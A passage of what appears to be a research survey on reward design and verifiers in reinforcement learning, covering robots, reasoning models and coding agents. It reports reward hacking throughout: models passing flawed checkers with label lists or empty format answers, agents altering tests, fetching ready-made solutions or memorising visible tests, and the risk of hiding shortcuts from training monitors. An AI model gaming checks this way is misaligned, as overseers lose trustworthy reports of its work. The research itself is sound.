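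Hazra and colleagues also used the winning driving reward to train new policies in heavier traffic. The reward still beat Eureka's, with a fitness of 0.68 against 0.57, but the car lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps on average. They suspect the policy's vision module failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the reward favoured behaviour that this learner could not produce.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

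There is a way to reward partial progress without the risk that the robot will settle for it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can safely add one particular kind of bonus to any reward. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ, a function that gives each state a number, for example higher numbers for states nearer the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

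γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem guarantees that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The bonuses cancel out. If γ is 1, an attempt that passes through states with potentials 0, 0.4 and 0.9 earns bonuses of 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to the last potential minus the first. Any detour that returns to an earlier state earns nothing overall. If the potential is set to 0 once the attempt ends, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out the general proof in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. The bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

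The earlier robot arm kept holding the cabinet handle because it received 1 point per step for holding the handle, only 0.5 per step for holding the door's inner edge, and a single bonus of 10 for fully opening the door. If the 1 and 0.5 are instead used as potentials, with γ = 1, the arm receives 0 at each step for holding the handle and −1 when the attempt ends. Moving to the edge subtracts 0.5, ending the attempt there subtracts another 0.5, and opening the door adds 10, for a total of 9. Opening the door therefore scores exactly 10 points more than holding the handle, which is the size of the outcome reward.

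Zhang and colleagues tested the difference with functions written by GPT-4o. The model splits a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and grasping it, and writes a program that measures overall progress. Their method uses this progress as Φ and adds a bonus for success. In one comparison on simulated tabletop tasks, they used the progress value directly as the reward. The robot's reward kept rising, but its success rate rose and then fell, which is reward hacking. Training stayed stable with the potential-based version. The direct version seems to have also lacked the success bonus, so the form of the progress term may not explain the whole difference.

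Typical model-written rewards don't meet the condition. The Eureka reward for turning an object favors a small rotation error at every step, so it depends on the current state instead of the change between states. It also replaces the task's outcome reward, so there is no original reward to which the theorem could apply.

Turning a progress function into a potential takes one extra line of code and guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays the best. It doesn't correct flaws in how that reward defines success, or guarantee that a learner will find that policy quickly. Wu and colleagues tried a potential-based bonus to smooth their 50-step switch, using the old critic's predictions as Φ. The score peaked at 0.314 and ended at 0.036, compared with 0.389 and 0.163 for the hard switch. After 50 steps the critic had learned very little, and its predictions probably added more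 noise than guidance.

### Why the best reward depends on the learner

The theorem is about optimal policies, which real robots rarely reach. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis argued that designed rewards are useful because agents have limits. An agent with unlimited computation and a perfect model of its world could do no better than to maximise the designer's true objective. But an agent that can plan only three steps ahead cannot see a payoff ten steps away, and a reward for moving closer can make up for this. The best training reward therefore depends on the agent's limits.

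Their argument concerns the choice of a reward for a given agent. It seems natural to extend it to a policy that is still learning, because training changes some of the agent's limits. A dense reward can compensate for an arm's inability to find the handle, but it is no longer needed for that once the arm can find it. This is a reason to expect results like those of Wu and colleagues, even though their own evidence is thin. It also suggests that a sufficiently competent policy may not need shaping at all.

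### Training competent robots on success alone

Robots increasingly start reinforcement learning with considerable competence. A vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands, usually learns first by imitating recorded demonstrations, much as a language model first learns from text. Developers can then train it with an outcome reward alone.

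*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes two such systems. SimpleVLA-RL uses GRPO, with the simulator's success check as the only reward. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, it reached nearly perfect performance. RIPT-VLA, which was designed to work without shaped rewards, critics or learned reward models, got similar results.

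RIPT-VLA compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. If two out of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0, as in GRPO.

Whether a success-only reward works depends on the starting policy. When Huang and colleagues trained an arm from scratch on the cabinet task's success measure alone, it scored 0.0007. Even a single demonstration can lead to enough early successes for the same kind of reward to work, and that reward has no progress term that could later pull the policy away from the task. It is still limited by saturation and by mistakes in the success check.

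Training on physical robots still tends to involve more than a binary success signal. RECAP, for example, trains a critic on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Wan and colleagues report that it more than doubled throughput on the hardest household tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

### How robot success is checked

In a simulator, the success check is usually a short program that reads the final state, such as whether the cup is on the shelf. This works because the simulator knows the exact position of every object, which a camera can only estimate. Wan and colleagues find in their survey that these checks are therefore largely confined to simulation. On physical robots, a person or a trained model has to judge success. A person's verdict is closer to what the task requires, but it is slow and expensive, while a model can judge cheaply and at every moment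 but is less certain to reflect the task.

A simulator's success check can be incomplete even when it uses exact positions. A robot can knock over everything else before putting the cup on the shelf, and a program that reads only the cup's final position will still return 1. Some benchmarks test safety separately from success, and their results show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

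Vision models make more basic errors. On one benchmark that people found easy, leading models made mistakes such as accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Accuracy also depends on the source of the video. One learned judge was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a predictive model than on recordings of the same tasks.

Such error rates can understate how often the judge will be wrong when it supplies the reward. Researchers normally measure them on ordinary attempts, but training steers the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including attempts it scores highly by mistake. A judge that is wrong once in a thousand ordinary attempts could be wrong far more often by the end of training. Wan and colleagues report that robotics researchers have barely studied how far a policy can train against a learned judge before the judge's score stops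 reflecting how well the policy does the task, and have no shared benchmark for measuring this.

One proposed test scores the first and last checkpoints with the judge used in training and with a panel of judges that the policy never trained against, then divides the panel's gain by the training judge's gain. Suppose the training judge's success rate rises from 40% to 90% and the panel's rises from 40% to 60%. The ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, so less than half of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's scores. A negative ratio would mean that the policy got worse by the panel's scores while its training reward went up. The ratio is only as informative as the panel, because several vision models trained on similar data could all mark the same failed drawer task as a success.

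## Answer checkers for reasoning models

Competition math problems have known answers, so a language model's success on them can be checked almost as exactly as a robot's success in a simulator. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The company released R1 in January 2025 and later published an account of it in *Nature*.

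### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a version called R1-Zero, which went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. For each question, GRPO sampled 16 responses and scored them with the sum of two rewards of equal weight:

- The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, test cases replace the reference answer.
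- The format reward pays for putting the working between a pair of markers, separate from the answer.

The format reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, but it can interfere with learning only briefly. Once every response follows the format, the bonus raises all 16 rewards and their mean by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantage.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and the model increasingly went back over earlier steps, although it received no reward specifically for checking its work.

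Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. They did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety to train the finished R1, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. They found that more steps with these models could lead to reward hacking.

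One part of R1-Zero's setup, the limit on response length, did become too restrictive during training. After 8,200 steps, Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The reference answers were still valid, but the old limit had presumably cut off some solutions before they reached an answer.

### What later models train on

A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential". R1's reasoning data covered mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Developers have since applied the same kind of reward to more tasks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the openly released OLMo 3 models also trained on instructions with constraints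 that a program can check.

Developers currently use models as well as programs to score answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists both RLVR and a model judge for OLMo 3, and only a model judge for the reasoning models in Mistral's Ministral 3 family. Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.

### Why a correct answer is hard to outgrow

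An answer checker rewards any solution that reaches the correct answer, whereas a shaped robot reward favors a particular way of reaching the goal, which a better policy may need to abandon. The correct answer is the same for weak and strong models, and the model cannot edit the reference answer used to check it.

This freedom also means that the checker gives full reward to bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. For example, a model could correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which is not a valid method. The same trick fails on most other fractions and earns no reward, so training on varied problems should discourage it. Training does not discourage reasoning in the same way if it skips a hard step but usually reaches the right answer. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's training data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

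Answer checkers also reward lucky guesses. R1's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Guessing doesn't earn more reward than solving the problem, but it makes the reward noisier because a correct guess scores the same as a correct derivation.

The reward also didn't require the reasoning to be readable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single response, so for R1 the developers added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance.

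Even comparing answers takes some care. To avoid comparing formulas, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. One original answer was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question gives the form of this answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. But a model that wrongly finds 12 − √6 also gets 12 + 1 + 6 = 19, and a model that writes the correct value as 11 − √24 gets 11 + 1 + 24 = 36, which the checker rejects.

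*DAPO* also reports that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on problems held back for validation, and attributes this to overfitting. So even when every reward is correct, progress has to be measured on problems from outside the training set.

### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

A developer could try to discourage guessing by giving a model a small reward for declining to answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the choice between a guaranteed reward and one that depends on a check. Let b be the reward for "I don't know", r the reward for a correct answer, and p the probability that the model is right when it answers. Answering earns pr on average, so training should favour answering when pr is greater than b and declining when pr is less than b.

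The small model in the experiment answered 70.1% of grade-school maths problems correctly. If r is 1 and b is 0.8, the ratio is 0.88, and the model should drift towards never answering. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same values give a ratio of 1.13 and should be harmless. The effect of this reward therefore depends on the model's skill, much as it does with shaped robot rewards.

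Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, some of which rewarded unproved claims instead of "I don't know". No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model nearly always taking the guaranteed reward. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided this outcome, because the model's accuracy rose fast enough to lift the ratio above 1.

They also tried changing the rewards during training. In a logic task, the model had to say whether a statement followed from given rules, and an unproved "yes" earned a guaranteed reward. When the correct answer was "no", a model trained from the start with a low reward for valid refutations answered "no" at most 47% of the time after 160 steps. A model trained first with a high reward for refutations and then with the low one answered "no" at least 67% of the time in three seeds.

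### Problems that no longer teach

A problem contributes to a GRPO update only if some attempts at it succeed and others fail. With 16 attempts and a probability p of success on each, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 15% |

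As a model improves, problems move down the table. Those near the bottom still cost 16 long responses each time, but usually teach nothing.

*DAPO* introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The system samples more problems than it needs, discards those whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. This raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42 to 50. The extra sampling did not add much to total training time, since the model needed fewer updates. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that together raised the score from 30 to 50, so its contribution might have been different if the developers had added it first.

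*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filter also discards most hard problems. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time and the filter discards the problem, although it may be what the model needs to practise. The alternative is to vary the number of attempts by problem. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success on this problem rises from 15% to 72%.

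*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems. The increase also applies to any wrong answer that the checker accepts.

### Difficulty that follows the learner

Filtering cannot help once the model has mastered the whole problem set. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, instead built 400 environments by hand, each with a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty and another that verifies the answers. In the sorting environment, for instance, a higher level means a longer list. Each environment adjusts its own difficulty:

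1. Training starts at level 0.
2. The system tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level in use.
3. When this accuracy reaches 90% over enough attempts, the system adds the next level.
4. Once the range of levels exceeds a set width, the system drops the easiest one.

The rule for a correct answer doesn't change from one problem instance to the next, so one program can check a list of any length, just as Eureka's pen-spinning reward worked for any target orientation. Checking can also be much easier than solving. For example, a program can create an integration problem by picking a function and differentiating it, so it already has the answer the model must find.

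Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed difficulty by training a seven-billion-parameter model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 and 1, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. With levels from 0 to 100, some problems remained useful, but far fewer than with adaptive difficulty, and accuracy was lower. Adaptive difficulty did about as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range had the unfair advantage of matching the test problems.

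Choosing a good fixed range by hand becomes impractical with many environments. When four models trained on 256 environments at once, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied across environments from 0 to 12.

A larger test started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours added 0.49 points. The two runs differed in both their tasks and how difficulty was set, so the whole gap can't be attributed to adaptive difficulty. The results do suggest that the model had little left to learn from the original problems but could still learn from others.

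Adaptive difficulty depends on an accurate verifier. If a policy finds a shortcut that the verifier accepts, its measured accuracy passes 90% and the system moves on to harder problems, even though the policy has not learned to solve the easier ones.

### A list of labels instead of a rule

Helff and colleagues found such a shortcut in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

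The usual checker runs the model's answer on the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. It can't look for one correct sentence, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Because it checks only the labels, it also accepts "train 0 goes east", which repeats the label without explaining it.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name and rerun the same answer. The rule about red cars still works because renaming doesn't change colours or other attributes, but the answer about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

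They tested models on 1,000 puzzles in four difficulty tiers. The table lists accuracy on the hardest tier, counting only answers that pass the renaming test.

| Model | RLVR in training | Shortcuts | Accuracy, hardest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 0 | 8% |
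| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | no | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4.5 | presumed not | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | presumed not | 0 | 1% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. Some answers openly listed the eastbound trains. Others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1", and so on through the cars of every eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. The models could also have put the list in this form because they were told to write a rule, and the outputs alone don't show which explanation is right.

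### Whether RLVR is the cause

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but their table doesn't establish this. Its labels for how OpenAI's models were trained are guesses, and those models also differ in size, age and how much reasoning they write out. GPT-5 mini, with the same training, took no shortcuts at low effort and 83 at high effort. Two of the three OLMo models took none, even though they are known to have been trained with RLVR. The Ministral models had fewer chances to take a shortcut because only about half of their answers were valid code.

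The two larger OLMo models make a better comparison because they had the same setup, except that OLMo 3.1 had more RLVR. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 in OLMo 3 to 13 in OLMo 3.1. That fits the hypothesis, though 13 out of 1,000 is a small number and comes from only one pair of models.

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy trained against the usual checker, and the other against a checker that renamed the trains before checking answers. They scored both copies with both checkers, with a maximum reward of 10.

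The first copy's two scores rose together for about 250 steps. Then the usual checker's score kept climbing while the renaming checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. The gap stayed close to zero for the second copy.

This shows that a flawed verifier can cause shortcuts. Since both copies were trained with RLVR, it also shows that RLVR doesn't produce this shortcut when the verifier rules it out. The usual checker worked well until the policy learned to exploit its gap, which makes this a clear case of a policy outgrowing a fixed verifier. The renaming checker served as the independent measure, like the fitness function F in robotics. The renaming checker may also have a gap, since an answer that identifies each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would still pass after the renaming without capturing the general pattern.

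### Correct format, poor answer

The gap between what a program checks and what a task asks for is easier to see in instruction-following tasks. A typical task combines a request, such as explaining a concept, with a constraint, such as a word limit, and the program checks only the constraint. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its response. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full credit. Three language-model judges gave this response an average of 2 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

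Among the frontier models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Some loss of quality is natural, because a constraint can make a good answer harder to write. Comparing the same models before and after training is more informative. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after the RLVR stage, which raised constraint satisfaction and lowered answer quality in every pair. That stage included other tasks, so they also trained five model configurations on instruction following alone. On average, the share of prompts with satisfied constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

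Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The verifier covers only the first term on the right, which measures whether the response meets the constraint. It leaves out the second term, which measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores well on the first and badly on the second.

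Rewarding the second term directly also fails, because the policy learns to write highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, uses the model from before reinforcement learning to set a target range for likelihood given the request alone. This model writes one response with the constraint and one without. The likelihood of the first usually becomes the lower limit, and the likelihood of the second the upper limit. A new response gets the verifier's reward if its likelihood is below the range, that reward plus 0.1 if its likelihood is inside the range and it meets at least one constraint, and 0 if its likelihood is above the range.

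With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose to 35% and answer quality stayed at 4.59. The rise in constraint satisfaction was less than half of that from training on the verifier alone, but some of that larger gain had come from responses that barely answered the request. On three other benchmarks, which grade responses against rubrics, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verifier alone did so in 14. Language models supplied the quality ratings and may have their own biases.

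IFBench, a widely used test of instruction following, would not have shown the decline because it also scores only the constraints. Yoon and colleagues report that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following by that score alone. Even with entirely new prompts, a benchmark is not an independent measure if it applies the same kind of check as the training reward.

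## Unit tests as rewards for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit a program over many steps. The usual reward is still 1 if its code passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describe problems they had with this reward when training their own models, and try three alternatives. They conclude that no fixed reward keeps working as the model improves.

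### From a merged change to a training task

Most training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Someone reports a problem, called an issue. A developer then proposes a change, called a pull request, which usually contains both a fix and new tests, and the project merges it. The Qwen Team's software turns such a change into a task in four steps:

1. It separates the fix from the tests.
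2. It restores the project to its state before the change, inside a container that holds all the software the project needs.
3. It writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
4. It checks that the script fails on the old code with only the new tests added, and passes once the fix is added too. If either check goes wrong, an agent repairs the script.

The policy receives the issue and the old code, and usually doesn't see the new tests.

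The last step shows that the original fix earns the reward and that unchanged code doesn't. It doesn't test any other solution. The developer who wrote the tests already knew the fix and wanted to protect it from later changes, so the tests may depend on details that nobody else would guess.

### Tests that don't match the task

The Qwen Team give examples of tasks that passed this check and were still unusable. One instruction consisted of the words "do-while loop", while the tests also required several operators that weren't in the instruction. Another referred to comments in a private chat channel. A third task was to fix a package that failed to load without an optional component, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations. In a fourth, the tests required a message to contain the original developer's spelling mistake, so a program that spelled the word correctly failed.

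To find such tasks, the team built a judge, a language-model agent that explores the project and checks whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. Training on the tasks the judge approved improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third. The judge also rejected a much larger share of the tasks the policy never solved, so some tasks that seemed hard were probably just faulty.

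Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked this more strictly on SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Two language models looked for test conditions that a correct fix could fail. For each suspect condition, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A condition counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 of the suspect conditions, and they agreed that 33 of these tested a detail that neither the issue nor the project specified.

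Sometimes one sentence was enough to repair a task. After the researchers added a missing requirement to one issue, the untrained model solved it in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

### Which faulty tasks affect training

In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found such faulty tests in 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. The second group matters more for training, because a task on which every attempt fails has no effect on GRPO's updates. If the tests reject only some correct fixes, the policy learns to prefer fixes that happen to match an unstated detail.

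A filter based on success rates, like those for maths problems, removes tasks that are never solved but keeps those with misleading rewards. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the never-solved tasks from the original set, average scores on two benchmarks did not improve. Training on an audited set raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points over the original set, averaged over three runs. The two sets were nearly the same in size and difficulty, so these modest gains come from correcting the reward.

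### Wrong patches that pass

A patch is a proposed change to the code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how easily a wrong patch can pass on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub tasks that developers had screened for quality. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass a task's tests while changing the program's behaviour, with up to three rounds of attempts. The first version of the paper reported that 28.5% of the tasks accepted such a patch. A later version corrects this figure, because three of the 14 tasks had accepted only patches that contained the real fix. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong:

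| Tasks that accept a wrong patch | Number out of 49 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the audit | 14 | 28.5% |
| Without patches that contain the real fix | 11 | 22.4% |
| Only patches that a human reader judged to be wrong | 8 | 16.3% |
| Only patches that go wrong on an input stated in the issue | 4 | 8.2% |

All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

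Rajan repeated the attack with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When it could see part of the real fix, it got wrong patches past the tests on 28 of the 49 tasks in one run. Without that help, its success rate was 32.0%. The tests were the same throughout, so their apparent reliability depended on the attacker's skill and information. A policy that improves during training could also find more of these gaps, although Rajan's attackers were told to look for them.

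Wrong patches also pass tests when nobody is looking for gaps in them, but estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Rajan confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%) in a public training set from NVIDIA, and 12 among 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from the top five models on another benchmark's leaderboard. These are lower bounds, since a patch counted only if several language-model reviews agreed that it was wrong. On SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues classified 26.1% of distinct passing patches as wrong. They counted a patch if two language models judged it incorrect and it broke something that worked in both the old code and the real fix. Two human reviewers checked 15 of these patches; one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

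Zhang and colleagues then added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Training with the stricter tests did not detectably change the policy's benchmark scores. The wrong patches may do little harm because most of each patch is still sound, or catching a quarter of them may be too little to show an effect.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS*, a project that adds model-written tests to SWE-bench Verified, had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to details of the original fix, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the final tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions and changed the rank of every submission.

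Repairing a benchmark by hand doesn't stop all wrong patches from passing its tests either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, but Rajan's newer attacker still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

### Shortcuts during training

Tests check only the final code, so they can't distinguish an agent that worked out a repair from one that copied it. The Qwen Team removed later project history from the containers and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then reviewed the agent's attempts for several kinds of shortcut, such as altering tests or writing code for particular test inputs. For most of these shortcuts, the attempts that used them passed less often than the average of 60%. The clearest exception was retrieving a ready-made solution, which occurred in only 4.32% of attempts. Of those, 72.34%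 passed, so training was likely to reinforce it.

The team therefore added a monitor to training. It checks the logged commands, network requests and edits from each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and penalizes the policy if it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a language-model agent reviews recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

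The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A "clean" pass is one that doesn't trigger the monitor. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts, average over three benchmarks | No monitor in training | Monitor in training |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
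| Passed cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was higher without the monitor, so anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the wrong model. Training on the tests without the monitor improved the policy at first, but increasingly rewarded it for avoiding the work. Late in that run, the total pass rate stayed high while the clean pass rate fell sharply.

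Much of the rise in clean passes may come from the policy attempting more tasks without shortcuts, rather than getting better at fixing bugs. Of the attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, about 65% passed when the policy was trained without monitoring and 61% when it was trained with it. This comparison is rough, since the policy trained without monitoring may have taken shortcuts mainly on the harder tasks.

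### An independent check on "clean"

The team used the same monitor to train the policy and to decide which passes were clean, so a policy that learned to hide a shortcut from the monitor would get the reward and its pass would count as clean. The monitor can also flag legitimate work. One of the team's examples of suspicious behaviour is an agent that creates a new test file to reproduce a bug, which is often good practice.

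Detecting shortcuts in an agent's log is hard. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 synthetic logs that human reviewers had checked, about half of them without a shortcut. On a measure that penalizes both missed shortcuts and false alarms, the best model scored 63% when it saw each log alongside others and 45% when it saw each log alone. The Qwen Team's monitor looks for specific evidence in real logs and may do better, but the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% doesn't measure how many shortcuts it missed.

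People could read a random sample of clean passes from both policies, without knowing which policy produced each one, to estimate how many shortcuts the monitor missed and how many honest attempts it flagged. The team could also test both policies in containers with no network access and no solution to find. If the monitored policy still did better there, its advantage wouldn't depend on how the monitor classifies those shortcuts. Finding patches that pass only because the original tests are weak would require additional tests that neither policy had trained on.

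### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use hidden tests in this way for agents that write whole programs. Each of their 30 tasks has a written specification, visible tests that check features separately, and hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test asks for both in one query. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes. The researchers measure

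gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so those tests no longer showed which programs worked. The gap grew with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code (the paper's abstract gives 28). Size explained only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Giving agents more rounds to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

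Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it includes ordinary bugs. One agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent whose database features fail in combination may just have designed the database badly. More capable models had smaller gaps, which may mean that they cheat less or that they are better at making the parts of a large program work together. In the Qwen Team's unmonitored training, by contrast, the gap between passes and clean passes widened. The *SpecBench* agents revised their code in response to the tests, but nobody trained the models on these tasks.

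### Judges that look at a web page and judges that use it

Passing tests isn't enough for a web page, because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen Team first used language-model judges that scored screenshots and source code against a checklist. The judges' ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual pairs of pages. The pairwise agreement matters more for training, because a policy trains on scores for individual pages.

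When the team trained a policy against such static judges, the policy wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. They then built a judge that uses the page. A language model plans clicks, key presses and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

The team attribute the improvement to rewarding what the page does instead of what its code looks like. That is plausible, since extra code doesn't make a button work. But the interactive judge also reads the source code, so longer code could still have raised the policy's score. The experiment shows that this judge was harder to exploit during the run, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

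The interactive judge also helped as a filter. The team sampled four pages per task and trained a model to imitate the ones the judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, which is better evidence of quality than a score from the judge.

### Users and agents as judges

Users know what they wanted but rarely give a score, so the Qwen Team had a language model label users' reactions in about 125,000 working conversations between their company's engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

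The team trained the policy directly on the conversations, raising the probability of responses that users liked and lowering the probability of those they rejected. They didn't train a reward model on these labels because they expected an improving policy to exploit it. Their method scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation of the same conversations, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on an internal programming benchmark. The results show that users' reactions contain useful information, but not how well the method works as the policy changes, since the conversations were a fixed record of an assistant's past behaviour.

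The last kind of reward is for agents that build a complete program from a description. An evaluator agent turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it. The team corrected these problems by rewriting the evaluator's instructions. The share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more detailed rules. The team used existing test suites to determine which program was best, so they still relied on unit tests to validate an evaluator meant for tasks that unit tests can't fully cover.

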